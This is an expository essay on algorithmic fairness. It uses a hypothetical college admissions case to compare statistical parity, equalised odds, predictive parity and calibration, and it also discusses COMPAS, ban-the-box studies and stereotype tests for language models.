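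An expensive therapy during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. The therapy is well worth having for a child who would otherwise develop the disorder, but harmful for any other child. A perfectly accurate test shows which children need it.

Suppose 200 of every 10,000 green children and 50 of every 10,000 orange children need the therapy. Doctors who follow the test treat 2% of the green group and 0.5% of the orange group, which violates parity. They could equalise the rates by denying the therapy to 150 green children who need it, giving it to 150 healthy orange children, or doing some of each, but any of these changes would harm some children without helping others.

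This differs from the usual complaint that parity reduces the total benefit. A policy with the highest total can still sacrifice some people for others, whereas here no child has any reason to want a different decision. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, a later paper by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, argues that a theory of justice specifies what each individual should get, and that group measures check whether departures from that ideal fall mainly on one group. The doctors' decisions contain no such departures, so a group measure has nothing to detect. The injustice is in the pollution and the job discrimination that exposed green mothers to it.

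A critic could object that a therapy that harms healthy people is unlike most goods that algorithms distribute. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a university place can harm a student if the course is too demanding, and that release on parole can harm someone who reoffends and returns to prison with a worse record. They are right, but unlike the doctors, the college has too few places and can't tell exactly who will finish. Many applicants it rejects would have benefited from a place, so they have a reason to want a different decision. The therapy example refutes the rule as a general principle, but it doesn't show that parity is wrong for the course.

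### Parity without injustice

In the second counterexample, a model decides where to send rescue drones after a flood. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people live in the suburbs. A drone is much more likely to save someone in the city, so a model that maximises lives saved sends most of the drones there. An orange person might then be ten times as likely to survive as a green person.

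Hertweck and colleagues assume that no injustice led to this pattern. People may have a mild preference for neighbours from their own group, which can separate two populations over time. The narrowed rule then does not support parity. Yet everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody should have a worse chance of survival because they live in a suburb. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness supports parity here, although they would balance it against the number of lives saved.

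They admit that this example is less robust. To see why, suppose 1,000 people in each group need rescue and there are 500 drones, each with an 80% chance of saving one person in the city or a 40% chance in the suburbs.

| Policy | Drones to city | Drones to suburbs | Orange people saved | Green people saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 500 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Equal numbers of drones | 250 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
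| Equal chances of rescue | 167 | 333 | 133 | 133 | 267 |

Statistical parity in sending drones sacrifices 100 lives. The argument from equal need instead supports equal chances of rescue, which sacrifices 133. Many people would accept some loss of life to give the suburbs a chance, but few would accept a loss this large.

Even so, the example shows that a case for parity can rest on people's equal claims to a good, whatever caused the difference between the groups. If every applicant has an equal claim to a college education, group B has some claim to equal places even if the 18-point gap has an innocent cause. Group B has no such claim if only people who are likely to finish have a claim to a college education.

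### Do common measures preserve injustice?

Wachter and colleagues argue that many popular fairness measures let decision-makers avoid asking whether a real difference is just. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor, which reproduces every label exactly, always satisfies it. Equalised odds, equal true positive rates and predictive parity all fit this definition, as do 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review. Statistical parity is "bias transforming", because a perfect predictor can fail it.

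A perfect predictor of who would finish the course would pick out 62% of A and 44% of B. If the college then held a lottery among these 530 people, A would get about 205 of the 350 places and B about 145. The result would satisfy equalised odds whether the 18-point gap came from free choices or from terrible schools, so a college that checked only equalised odds would never have to say which.

When base rates differ between groups, the college can satisfy both parity and equalised odds only by admitting would-be finishers and would-be dropouts at the same rate, as a lottery among all applicants would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends examining base rates before relying on parity.

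Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions in fields with a history of unjust inequality, at least where the law aims to improve disadvantaged groups' real chances, as they think European law does. They accept both kinds of measure for diagnosing problems. They assume that some existing inequality is wrong, and they say that anyone who rejects this assumption can reject their conclusion.

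However, satisfying a bias-transforming measure does not guarantee a narrower gap. Wachter and colleagues include conditional statistical parity in their list of such measures. The college's original rule satisfies it within each test band, yet the rule produces a 30-point gap in selection rates, which is wider than the gap in the labels. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may choose a convenient feature for such comparisons, and they want developers to publish their choices.

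Other researchers prefer bias-preserving measures. Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, used one to study how visible male and female professors in Germany were in Google searches and publication databases. They argue that correcting for past injustice requires a picture of an ideal world, but people with different values would picture it differently, and no dataset could capture it. This is a good reason for a search engine to reflect the world as it is, but it is less convincing for a college, because a college's decisions help determine who will have qualifications in future.

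A more serious reply is that ignoring a real difference can hurt the people it is meant to help. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting reoffending. If men reoffend more often, forcing equal results for men and women could keep women in prison longer despite their lower risk. Wachter and colleagues concede a similar point about loans. If injustice has left a group with low wages, forcing equal results could give its members loans they can't repay and bankrupt some of them. A bank that believes single parenthood explains women's missed payments might help them more by offering flexible repayment dates.

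Parity can help or harm members of B, depending on how many places the course has. If dropping out is as bad for a student as finishing is good, a place on average benefits middle scorers but harms low scorers. With 350 places, parity gives B's extra places to middle scorers, who gain on average. With 650 places, parity would require admitting 325 students from B, including 75 low scorers, who would be worse off on average.

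### Who should repair the injustice?

Even if bad schools caused the whole gap, the college did not run them. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises current approaches for asking whether there is discrimination but not who discriminated or what the present decision-maker should do about it.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that decision-makers have a duty not to compound injustice, which they do if they treat the effects of a past wrong as a reason to make its victim worse off. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) explains that this duty applies even if someone else committed the original wrong, and even if fulfilling it would bankrupt a business. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies the idea to the hospital software that used past costs to measure need, and so treated low past spending on Black patients as a reason to give them less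 care. The paper contrasts Hellman with Eidelson, who thinks a severe pattern of unequal opportunity is enough to raise moral concern, whether or not it began with an injustice.

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, object that Hellman's principle doesn't distinguish between cases that seem morally different. They compare two systems for deploying police. One sends officers to places with a history of crime. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to detect crimes as they happen. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where past injustice has led to more crime, so both expose innocent residents there to more stops and searches. Hellman's principle counts against both systems, yet the cameras seem less unfair.

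Loi and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the injustice. Camera footage would still be informative, but past crime rates mostly would not, because crime would be spread more evenly (except in places such as busy stations and nightlife districts). If evidence fails this test, they recommend more caution in using it to punish people or restrict their liberty.

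The college can still use the test to compare features, even though rejecting an applicant is not a punishment. A low mark in mathematics would probably predict trouble on a mathematical course even in a just society. A postcode that predicts dropping out only because its residents are poor would not predict it in a just society, so the college has a stronger reason to stop using postcodes than to stop using marks. The test does not settle what the college owes to people whose marks are low because of bad schools.

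The law was also unsettled when Wachter and colleagues wrote. Europe bans indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Some scholars infer from this ban a duty to prevent unjustified group disadvantage, which would apply to public and private bodies regardless of who caused the disadvantage. But European law had established active duties only in a few narrow areas, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled people.

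There is a good case for making the state responsible. It can improve schools, which also helps children who would otherwise never apply, and it can spread the cost across all taxpayers. If the college uses parity instead, 75 high scorers from A lose their places, although they did nothing to harm group B. On the other hand, current applicants can't wait for better schools, which is a reason for the college to act. A public college is also part of how the state provides education, which makes it harder to argue that the problem is not the college's responsibility.

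The state and the college could share the work. If the state paid for 150 extra places and the college gave them to B's middle scorers, it would admit 250 people from each group. Nobody from A would lose a place, and the expected number of finishers would rise from 280 to 370. But A's 150 middle scorers have the same 60% chance of finishing and would get none of the extra places. The college could tell them that B's middle scorers had overcome worse schools to earn the same marks. It could not say this if the 18-point gap came from free choices.

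## Choosing a statistical measure that matches the moral view

A college that has decided how much of the gap between groups of applicants is fair still needs a way to check its admissions rule. It can compare the groups' selection rates, their error rates or the later success of the people it admits, but a rule that looks fair on one measure often looks unfair on another. Two teams of researchers have tried to match each measure to a doctrine of equality of opportunity, and they disagree about all the main measures.

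### Benefit as what people get minus what they merit

Heidari and colleagues start from the benefit u that a person receives from a model:

u = a − m

Here a is what a person gets, and m is what she merits, meaning what she would get if the decision depended only on things she is accountable for. If an employee's experience merits a salary of $40,000 and the model gives her $45,000, her benefit is $5,000. Models inevitably make mistakes, and some people gain from them while others lose. Heidari and colleagues require people of equal merit to have the same prospects of gaining or losing, whatever their group. This is the economists' formula for equality of opportunity, with merit in place of effort.

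The resulting measure depends on how the college defines a and m. Suppose a represents admission, with a value of 1 for an admitted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The college can then make either of two assumptions about merit.

| What applicants merit | Applicant | Benefit if admitted | Benefit if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their true label | Would finish | 0 | −1 |
| Their true label | Would drop out | 1 | 0 |
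| The same for everyone | Anyone | 0 | −1 |

If merit is the true label, the college compares would-be finishers in A with would-be finishers in B. Each has a benefit of 0 if admitted and −1 if rejected, so the two groups have the same prospects only if the college admits the same share of each. Would-be dropouts have a benefit of 1 if admitted and 0 if rejected, so the college must also admit the same share of them from A and B. Together, these two requirements are called equalised odds.

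If everyone merits a place equally, the college compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B. The benefits are again 0 and −1, so the groups have the same prospects only if their selection rates match, a condition called statistical parity.

Heidari and colleagues derive a third measure, equal accuracy, by letting *a* record whether the model made a mistake and setting everyone's merit to zero. The college's original rule, which admits everyone in the high band, satisfies this measure exactly. It makes 160 wrong decisions about each group of 500, so it is 68% accurate for both. But in A, 50 of the mistakes admit people who would drop out and 110 reject people who would finish, while in B the figures are 20 and 140. Heidari and colleagues object that equal accuracy ignores whether a mistake helps or harms the person.

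It is easy to pick the wrong measure even when you have the formula. Heidari and colleagues illustrate statistical parity with an invasive medical examination that is worth 1 to a patient with the disease and −1 to a healthy one. Avoiding the examination is worth −1 to a patient with the disease and 1 to a healthy one. They assume that every patient merits the best result. Under these assumptions, a correct decision gives a benefit of 0 and any mistake gives −2, so the formula requires equal accuracy rather than statistical parity. Statistical parity would require doctors to examine both groups at the same rate even if the disease were much more common in one.

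### Predictive parity and the trouble with two ranks

To derive predictive parity, Heidari and colleagues swap the two quantities, so that the true label is what a person gets and the model's prediction is what she merits. Her benefit is the label minus the prediction. An admitted applicant merits 1, so her benefit is 0 if she finishes and −1 if she drops out. A rejected applicant merits 0, so her benefit is 1 if she would have finished and 0 otherwise. Comparing people with the same prediction gives the fuller version of predictive parity, which covers rejected as well as admitted applicants.

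Heidari and colleagues do not count this measure as Rawlsian, because they read Rawls as requiring a kind of merit that the model cannot affect. They present it as luck egalitarian, using Roemer's idea of comparing people at the same rank within their type. In their proof, a yes-or-no prediction has only two values, so there are only two ranks, and comparing people at the same rank is the same as comparing people with the same prediction.

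The step from predictions to ranks fails when the groups have different selection rates. The original rule selects the top 50% of A and the top 20% of B. At the 60th percentile, it accepts A's applicant and rejects B's, so two people with the same rank have different predictions. They also have different expected benefits. A's applicant has a 20% chance of dropping out, so the expected benefit is −0.2. B's applicant has a 35% chance of finishing, the rate among B's rejected applicants, so the expected benefit is +0.35.

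A rule that satisfies predictive parity in full does no better. With 350 places, the best such rule admits about 298 people from A and 52 from B. In each group, about 77% of the admitted and 40% of the rejected would finish. A person at the 60th percentile is still admitted in A and rejected in B. Unless the model makes no mistakes, the proof works only if both groups have the same selection rate. A rule with equal selection rates can satisfy predictive parity in full only if the base rates are also equal. For a model that makes mistakes, the claimed link between predictive parity and Roemer therefore fails whenever base rates differ, which is the difference that makes fairness hard to judge.

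The assumptions behind predictive parity can still be reasonable without Roemer's theory. The law punishes drunk drivers whether or not they crash, so it holds people accountable for the risk they take. Heidari and colleagues also imagine an online course with a difficult oral exam that students who fail can't retake for a year. A model uses students' study habits to tell them whether they are likely to pass. The exam result, not the prediction itself, helps or harms them, and they are responsible for how they studied. It would be unfair if "you will pass" were less reliable for Black students than for Asian students.

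This fits advice much better than admissions. A student can still take the exam if the model predicts she will fail, but an applicant whom the college rejects can't finish the course, so she doesn't get the outcome that her true label describes.

### An experiment with invented benefits

Heidari and colleagues also proposed their own measure, the average benefit of the worst-off group, which a developer should maximize while keeping the model's error below a limit. Roemer's method for judging a policy before effort is known has the same form.

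They tested it on a dataset describing 1,994 American communities, with a linear model that predicted violent crime per person. They reversed the scale so that higher numbers meant less crime. Let s be a neighbourhood's predicted safety and y its actual safety. They assumed these benefits:

mostly white neighbourhoods: u = 1 + 0.5sy − 0.5s

other neighbourhoods: u = 1 + 3sy + 2s − y

For comparison, they used an earlier method that controls the difference in the two groups' errors. It soon brought that difference to zero, but the worst-off group's average benefit was very low. Under their own method, both the difference in errors and the worst-off group's benefit grew as they relaxed the limit on error. They concluded that the wrong measure can have "devastating consequences" for a disadvantaged group.

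That conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because Heidari and colleagues say they made up the benefits for illustration. Their formulas are also odd. Raising predicted safety by 0.1 adds between 0.2 and 0.5 to the benefit of a neighbourhood that is not mostly white, but it never adds to the benefit of a mostly white one and usually reduces it slightly. A method designed to optimize one measure will also normally score better on it than a method designed to optimize another. The experiment does illustrate that equal errors can coincide with low welfare, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much it matters in real neighbourhoods.

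### The rival mapping

Arif Khan and colleagues argue that statistical parity, equalised odds and equal accuracy do not express Rawls's principle, because each measure applies to only a single decision. They instead match equalised odds and predictive parity to doctrines about fair contests.

| Measure | Heidari and colleagues | Arif Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Rawls, if everyone merits the same | Not Rawls |
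| Equalised odds | Rawls, if merit is the true label | Formal-plus |
| Predictive parity | Luck egalitarian, if merit is the prediction | Formal |

The same team took a different view in 2021. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* treated a test's equal accuracy across groups as part of formal equality, and reported statistical parity and equalised odds as the usual ways to express Rawls's principle in software. The mathematics had not changed by 2022, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the doctrines.

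Their match between formal equality and predictive parity is weak. They describe predictive parity as giving all qualified people the same chance of a positive outcome, which treats the outcome as getting a place. In the formula, the outcome is the true label, which here means finishing the course. Suppose the college had only 300 places and gave them to all 250 high scorers from A and to 50 of the 100 from B. In both groups, 80% of those admitted would finish, so predictive parity would hold among them. Yet the college would have turned away half of B's high scorers because of their group, which formal equality forbids. Conversely, a college with 650 places that admitted the high and middle bands would treat equal marks equally but violate predictive parity.

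Arif Khan and colleagues also match calibration to formal equality. This match works better, because a college that uses calibrated scores at least treats equally promising people alike.

Their match between formal-plus and balanced errors has a different problem. Formal-plus corrects a test only if the test underestimates a group, but equalizing error rates can require changes even when it doesn't. The college's test underestimates neither group, yet to bring both true positive rates to about 51%, the college would have to admit roughly 197 people from A and 153 from B.

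The original rule admits the high band, which includes 200 of the 310 would-be finishers in A but only 80 of the 220 in B. The true positive rates therefore differ, even though the test is right about every band in both groups. An auditor who finds unequal true positive rates has a reason to check whether the test underestimates someone, but hasn't shown that it does.

### Why the measures conflict

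The odds of finishing are the number of finishers divided by the number of dropouts. Let t be the share of would-be finishers whom the college admits, and f the share of would-be dropouts. Then in each group

odds among the admitted = (t / f) × odds among all applicants

The original rule gives odds of 4 to 1 among the admitted in both groups. The odds among all applicants are 310 to 190 in A, or 1.63, and 220 to 280 in B, or 0.79. So t/f has to be 2.45 in A and 5.09 in B. If the college made t and f the same in both groups, the odds among the admitted would differ, because the odds among applicants do. Chouldechova used a similar equation to prove that predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates. The main exceptions are equal base rates and a rule that never admits anyone who would drop out.

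Surprisingly, fewer students would finish the course under full equalised odds than under statistical parity. The best rule that satisfies equalised odds and fills every place admits about 188 people from A and 162 from B, of whom 257 would finish, compared with 265 under parity. A's best applicants are its high scorers, which limits how well the college can separate A's finishers from its dropouts. To match A's error rates, the college has to choose less carefully in B. It could admit all of B's high scorers along with 36 middle scorers and 26 low scorers, while turning away 114 middle scorers who have three times the low scorers' chance of finishing. Even then, 80% of the students admitted from A would finish but only 66% of those from B.

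The conflict does not depend on the college's admission cutoff. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, would-be finishers have the same average score across groups, and would-be dropouts do too.

The course example shows why the three conditions can't all hold at once. Calibrated scores must add up to the number of people who finish, which is 310 in A and 220 in B. In each group, the people who would drop out hold 92 of these points, an average of 0.48 for A's 190 dropouts and 0.33 for B's 280. The finishers' scores therefore add up to 92 less than the number of finishers, so they average 0.70 in A and 0.58 in B. If the base rates had been equal, the two groups' averages could have matched.

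According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. Few people want any of these measures to hold exactly, though, and a small difference in error rates is less worrying than a large one. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore examines how far a model must depart from Kleinberg's three conditions. If the model's scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, the weighted sum of its departures equals a fixed amount, which the paper calls the total unfairness budget. A developer who reduces one departure without changing that total must increase another.

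These results assume that people's behaviour is fixed. If people respond to the rule, base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that, in that case, a decision-maker can overcome the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates by adjusting the stakes of the decision. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends removing the causes of unequal base rates in society, which in the college example would mean improving B's schools.

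### Two moral readings of the conflict

Heidari and colleagues think the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity matters less than it seems. Equalised odds rests on the assumption that the true label represents merit, and predictive parity on the assumption that the prediction does. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so a decision-maker rarely has a moral reason to want both measures.

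This is a good reply to someone who treats fairness measures as a checklist, but it is less convincing when a decision affects people in two ways. Students benefit both from getting a place on the course and from finishing it. Applicants from B who would finish can complain that they are less likely to get in than those from A who would finish. If the college then equalises the odds, the students it admits from B can complain that they were let in with a 66% chance of finishing, while A's students have an 80% chance. Neither complaint is based on a confusion about merit, and the college can't fully answer both.

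Arif Khan and colleagues see the conflict as one between rewarding past performance and estimating future performance. They argue that a contest can't do both fairly if people haven't had fair chances in life. They treat base rates as a rough sign of those chances.

The course is a counterexample because the measures conflict even though its test rewards past work, since higher marks get people in, and predicts accurately for both groups. Predictive parity and equal error rates both use finishing the course as the future event, and differ only in whether they group people by the decision or by whether they finished. Base rates also don't reliably indicate fair chances. They could differ because of free choices, or match in an unfair society if only the most determined members of B applied.

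### COMPAS

ProPublica checked COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, by following defendants from Broward County for two years. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as higher-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, out of all | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher-risk, out of those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
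| Rated low-risk, out of those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, out of those rated higher-risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Reoffended, out of those rated low-risk | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica based its case on the second row and on the third, where white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, relied on comparisons like the one in the fourth row, where a higher-risk rating was slightly more reliable for Black defendants than for white ones.

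The base rates account for much of the gap in the second row. Suppose that, in both groups, the tool had caught 72% of reoffenders and 63% of those it rated higher-risk had reoffended. These were the actual rates for Black defendants. The tool would still have wrongly flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white defendants who did not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in a computed example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives, although the scores are calibrated. ProPublica's figures are therefore what we would expect from a fallible tool that is equally well calibrated for both groups. This explanation doesn't make the errors harmless, and it assumes that the records of reoffending are accurate, which is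 doubtful when they are based on arrests.

Arif Khan and colleagues see Northpointe as defending formal equality, since its tool accurately rewarded and punished people for past behaviour, and ProPublica as defending formal-plus. They find ProPublica's case more compelling because the purpose of COMPAS is to predict future crime. But Northpointe's measure is also about future crime, since it asks how many people with a given rating go on to reoffend. (Arif Khan and colleagues think courts should not use such a tool at all.)

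A useful way to choose a measure is to ask what the rating is for. If a judge uses it to keep people in jail, a false positive is someone jailed who would have done nothing wrong if released. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that due process then calls for equal false positive rates across groups. It argues for equal false negative rates when a screening test only leads to a second look, and for calibration when a doctor has to interpret a clinical score.

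Arif Khan and colleagues treat COMPAS as a way to distribute help such as counselling. Because the benefit is different, the same figures support a different complaint. The tool would offer help to 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, so white defendants who needed counselling would lose out.

### Fair equality of chances

The benefit and its justification are the two things that a principle called fair equality of chances asks a decision-maker to specify. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, trace it to the 2019 version of Heidari and colleagues' paper and to later work by Michele Loi, Anders Herlitz and Hoda Heidari. It requires that, for every level of justification j and every pair of groups g and g′,

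F(b | g, j) = F(b | g′, j)

Here F(b | g, j) is the share of people in group g with justification j whose benefit is b or lower. The justification can be merit, need or a right, so the principle applies to medicine and public assistance as well as to jobs. A group counts only if membership in it affects how people treat each other across much of social life. A rule that favoured people born on even dates would be arbitrary but would not violate the principle.

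Each measure follows from a choice of what counts as the benefit and what justifies differences in it. If the benefit is the decision and the true label justifies differences, the result is equalised odds. If nothing justifies a difference, the result is statistical parity. If the benefit is the true label and the decision justifies differences, the result is predictive parity. Predictive parity then compares people who received the same decision rather than people at the same rank, so the difficulty at the 60th percentile disappears. It also has no real connection to luck egalitarianism, although one had been supposed.

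Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, built a step-by-step procedure on the principle, in which the decision-maker first makes the moral assessment and then looks up which established measure matches it. This order is sensible because it makes it harder to choose a measure for its convenient result and justify it afterwards. But the principle doesn't determine which justification is correct, so two colleges can follow the procedure carefully and choose different measures.

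It also doesn't measure equality between individuals. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be shared should have equal chances of getting it, and Sune Holm argues that measures such as equalised odds apply this idea. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Broome's principle is about the chances of actual individuals, while these measures compare groups. When the college gives would-be finishers in both groups a 51% chance on average, a would-be finisher from B with a high mark is certain of a place and one with a low mark has no chance. Broome would want a lottery among everyone with an equal claim, which the college couldn't hold without knowing who would finish.

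Separating the model from the decision can also reduce the conflict. The philosopher Beigang treats fair prediction and fair allocation as distinct problems with different solutions, and argues that this resolves some of the paradoxes. A college could require calibrated scores, so that its staff know what a score means, and then choose a fair way to allocate places using them. It would still face a conflict between fairness measures for the final decision.

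### Applying the principle to generated text

Language models write text and don't usually hand out places, so it is often unclear who benefits or what would justify a difference. Truong and colleagues used fair equality of chances to examine three popular tests for stereotypes. One counts words that mark a group as different from a dominant one. Another changes a detail such as a person's occupation and compares how positive the resulting text is. The third scores the emotional content of words. All three rest on the assumption that nothing can justify a difference between groups.

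This assumption is sometimes wrong. One test asks for stories about a day in the life of a janitor and of an office worker. If the janitor is miserable and exhausted while the office worker is relaxed and confident, the test counts this difference as bias. Truong and colleagues point out that it might reflect real differences in pay, hours or working conditions. They object that the test's designers never said why occupation should make no difference. They don't claim that the stories always reflect real conditions, and a model that made every janitor miserable would be stereotyping.

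Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Who Should Be Generated?*, where they asked six leading language models to invent an American chief executive 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of the population. Every model greatly overrepresented women by either standard, but the size of the gap depends on which standard is used.

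Zheng and colleagues argue for the population figure when a user simply asks for a character. The share among actual executives results partly from discrimination and from unequal education and promotion, and a model should match it only if the user has a reason to want a realistic workforce. The same dispute arises over whether an accurate record of a gap makes the gap a fair standard. An evaluator could also aim for equal numbers in every category. For sex, this is almost the same as matching the population, but for religion or ethnicity it can be very different. In a larger test of 51,840 generated texts, switching the standard from population shares to equal categories changed the models' measured distance from the standard by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

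### From assumptions to places

The college has 350 places to give, and an applicant it rejects can't finish, so measures that treat a place as the benefit suit it best. If it thinks everyone who would finish has an equal claim to a place, equal true positive rates are a better choice than equalised odds, which makes it turn away promising applicants to equalise admission rates among future dropouts. But if members of B drop out because they have to work nights, the label is a poor reason to give them fewer places, and the case for statistical parity is stronger.

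The table shows the rule with the most expected finishers under each view, assuming the college fills every place.

| Benefit | What can justify a difference | Measure | Places, A | Places, B | Expected finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place | The test band | Conditional statistical parity | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| A place | Nothing | Statistical parity | 175 | 175 | 265 |
| A place | Whether the applicant would finish | Equalised odds | 188 | 162 | 257 |
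| A place, for would-be finishers only | Nothing | Equal true positive rates | 197 | 153 | 269 |
| A correct decision | Nothing | Equal accuracy | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| Finishing, for admitted students only | Nothing | Predictive parity among the admitted | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| Finishing | The college's decision | Predictive parity in full | 298 | 52 | 269 |

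## Deciding which sensitive features may be used

The college can apply its original rule without knowing anyone's group, because the rule admits everyone in the high band. Most of the alternatives need more information. The college would have to look up each applicant's group to give each group 175 places, or to equalise true positive rates by giving 197 places to A and 153 to B. It may not be entitled to do that, even if it has chosen the right measure.

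"Using group membership" can mean three things. When it is an input to the decision, two applicants with the same mark can get different results because one is from A and the other from B. When it is used in training, past applicants' groups can shape the model or the choice of thresholds, even if the finished rule doesn't use a new applicant's group. When it is used in auditing, the college makes its decisions without group membership and then compares how the groups fared. Separate thresholds for A and B use group membership both in training and as an input, because the college needs group data to set the thresholds and each applicant's group to apply the right one.

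### What each doctrine permits

The table shows how the doctrines and two assumptions apply to these uses. The assumptions are that the data are accurate (WYSIWYG) and that the groups are equal or should be treated as equal (WAE).

| View | Input to the decision | Training or setting thresholds | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Formal equality, strict | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
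| Formal equality as calibration | Required if equal marks mean unequal chances | Required in the same case | Required |
| Formal-plus | Required if the test underestimates a group | Required to work out the correction | Required |
| Rawls, applied to schools | Not needed | Not needed | Required |
| Rawls, applied to admissions | Required | Required | Required |
| Luck egalitarian, by Roemer's method | Required if group is a circumstance | Required in the same case | Required |
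| WYSIWYG | Needed only for equalised odds | Needed only for equalised odds | Needed to check equalised odds |
| WAE | Needed for parity if the marks show a gap | Needed in the same case | Needed to check parity |

An audit changes nobody's result, so even a strict supporter of formal equality can accept one. But if the college adjusts its rule to narrow a gap found in the audit, group data have shaped the rule, which she opposes. She can act on an audit only if it reveals a fault she would object to anyway, such as a model that rewards something irrelevant.

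The table also contains a paradox, because luck egalitarians are the most determined to stop circumstances such as race from affecting people's results, yet Roemer's method requires the college to know every applicant's race. Without that information, all applicants would belong to one type, and the college would again give 250 places to A and 100 to B. A strict supporter of formal equality doesn't need to know applicants' race, but accepts that upbringing will affect the result.

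The paradox is less strange than it sounds, because nobody can correct for an influence without knowing whom it affected. American lawyers have a similar dispute between "anticlassification", which forbids sorting people by race, and "antisubordination", which forbids practices that keep a racial group in an inferior position. Someone who holds the second view may have to sort people by race to help them.

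Race often matters to a luck egalitarian because it goes with bad schools or poor parents, so the college could partly avoid the problem by recording those instead. If it lists only parents' education as a circumstance, B gets about 143 places. This is fairer to a poor applicant from A, and it avoids telling anyone that they got in because of their race. But it misses any effect race has by itself. If teachers gave members of B lower marks for the same work, information about their parents would not show it.

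### Hiding criminal records from employers

Hiding a sensitive feature from decision-makers would be an attractive compromise if it removed the feature's influence. The best-known experiment on this is "ban the box" laws, which stop American employers from asking about convictions on application forms. Supporters hoped these laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have a criminal record.

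For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after these laws took effect. The applicants were all young men seeking entry-level jobs. They were randomly assigned a criminal conviction or none, and a distinctively Black or white name. The callback rates below are from *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. They cover companies that had to remove the question.

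| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

The first gap is small enough to be due to chance. The second means that white applicants got 43% more callbacks. White applicants with convictions gained a lot from the law, and Black applicants with convictions gained much less. Black applicants without convictions lost callbacks, since they could no longer show a clean record.

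Employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without. When employers lost this information, they seem to have guessed from race instead. Agan and Starr think they guessed badly because they had exaggerated ideas of how much conviction rates differ by race. This view is supported by the finding that applicants with a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma did no worse, although the certificate predicts a criminal record much better than race does.

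Arif Khan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that formal equality, understood as blindness, is often too weak. It is better evidence against hiding one feature while leaving a correlated one visible. A strict supporter of formal equality would also hide the names, a possible remedy that J-PAL suggests but that nobody had yet tested in this setting. The experiment also measured human stereotypes. A model trained on good data would not exaggerate the link between race and convictions, but it would use any link that existed if its inputs included race or a proxy for it.

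### Models that are blind only at the end

Some developers want a model that selects people at equal rates across groups without using group membership in its decisions. They use group membership in training but leave it out of the finished model's inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined how these methods affect individuals. The finished model can narrow the gap in selection rates only by favouring other features that are more common in the disadvantaged group.

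They first invented 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but tended to be longer among women. One of these methods nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule because their hair was short, and several long-haired men gained jobs.

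Few employers would give a model data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's degree in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's recorded acceptances to rejections. The remaining features, such as country and area of interest, only weakly predicted an applicant's sex. Even so, the method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other features were more typical of men. Many of those who gained places were men with features more typical of women.

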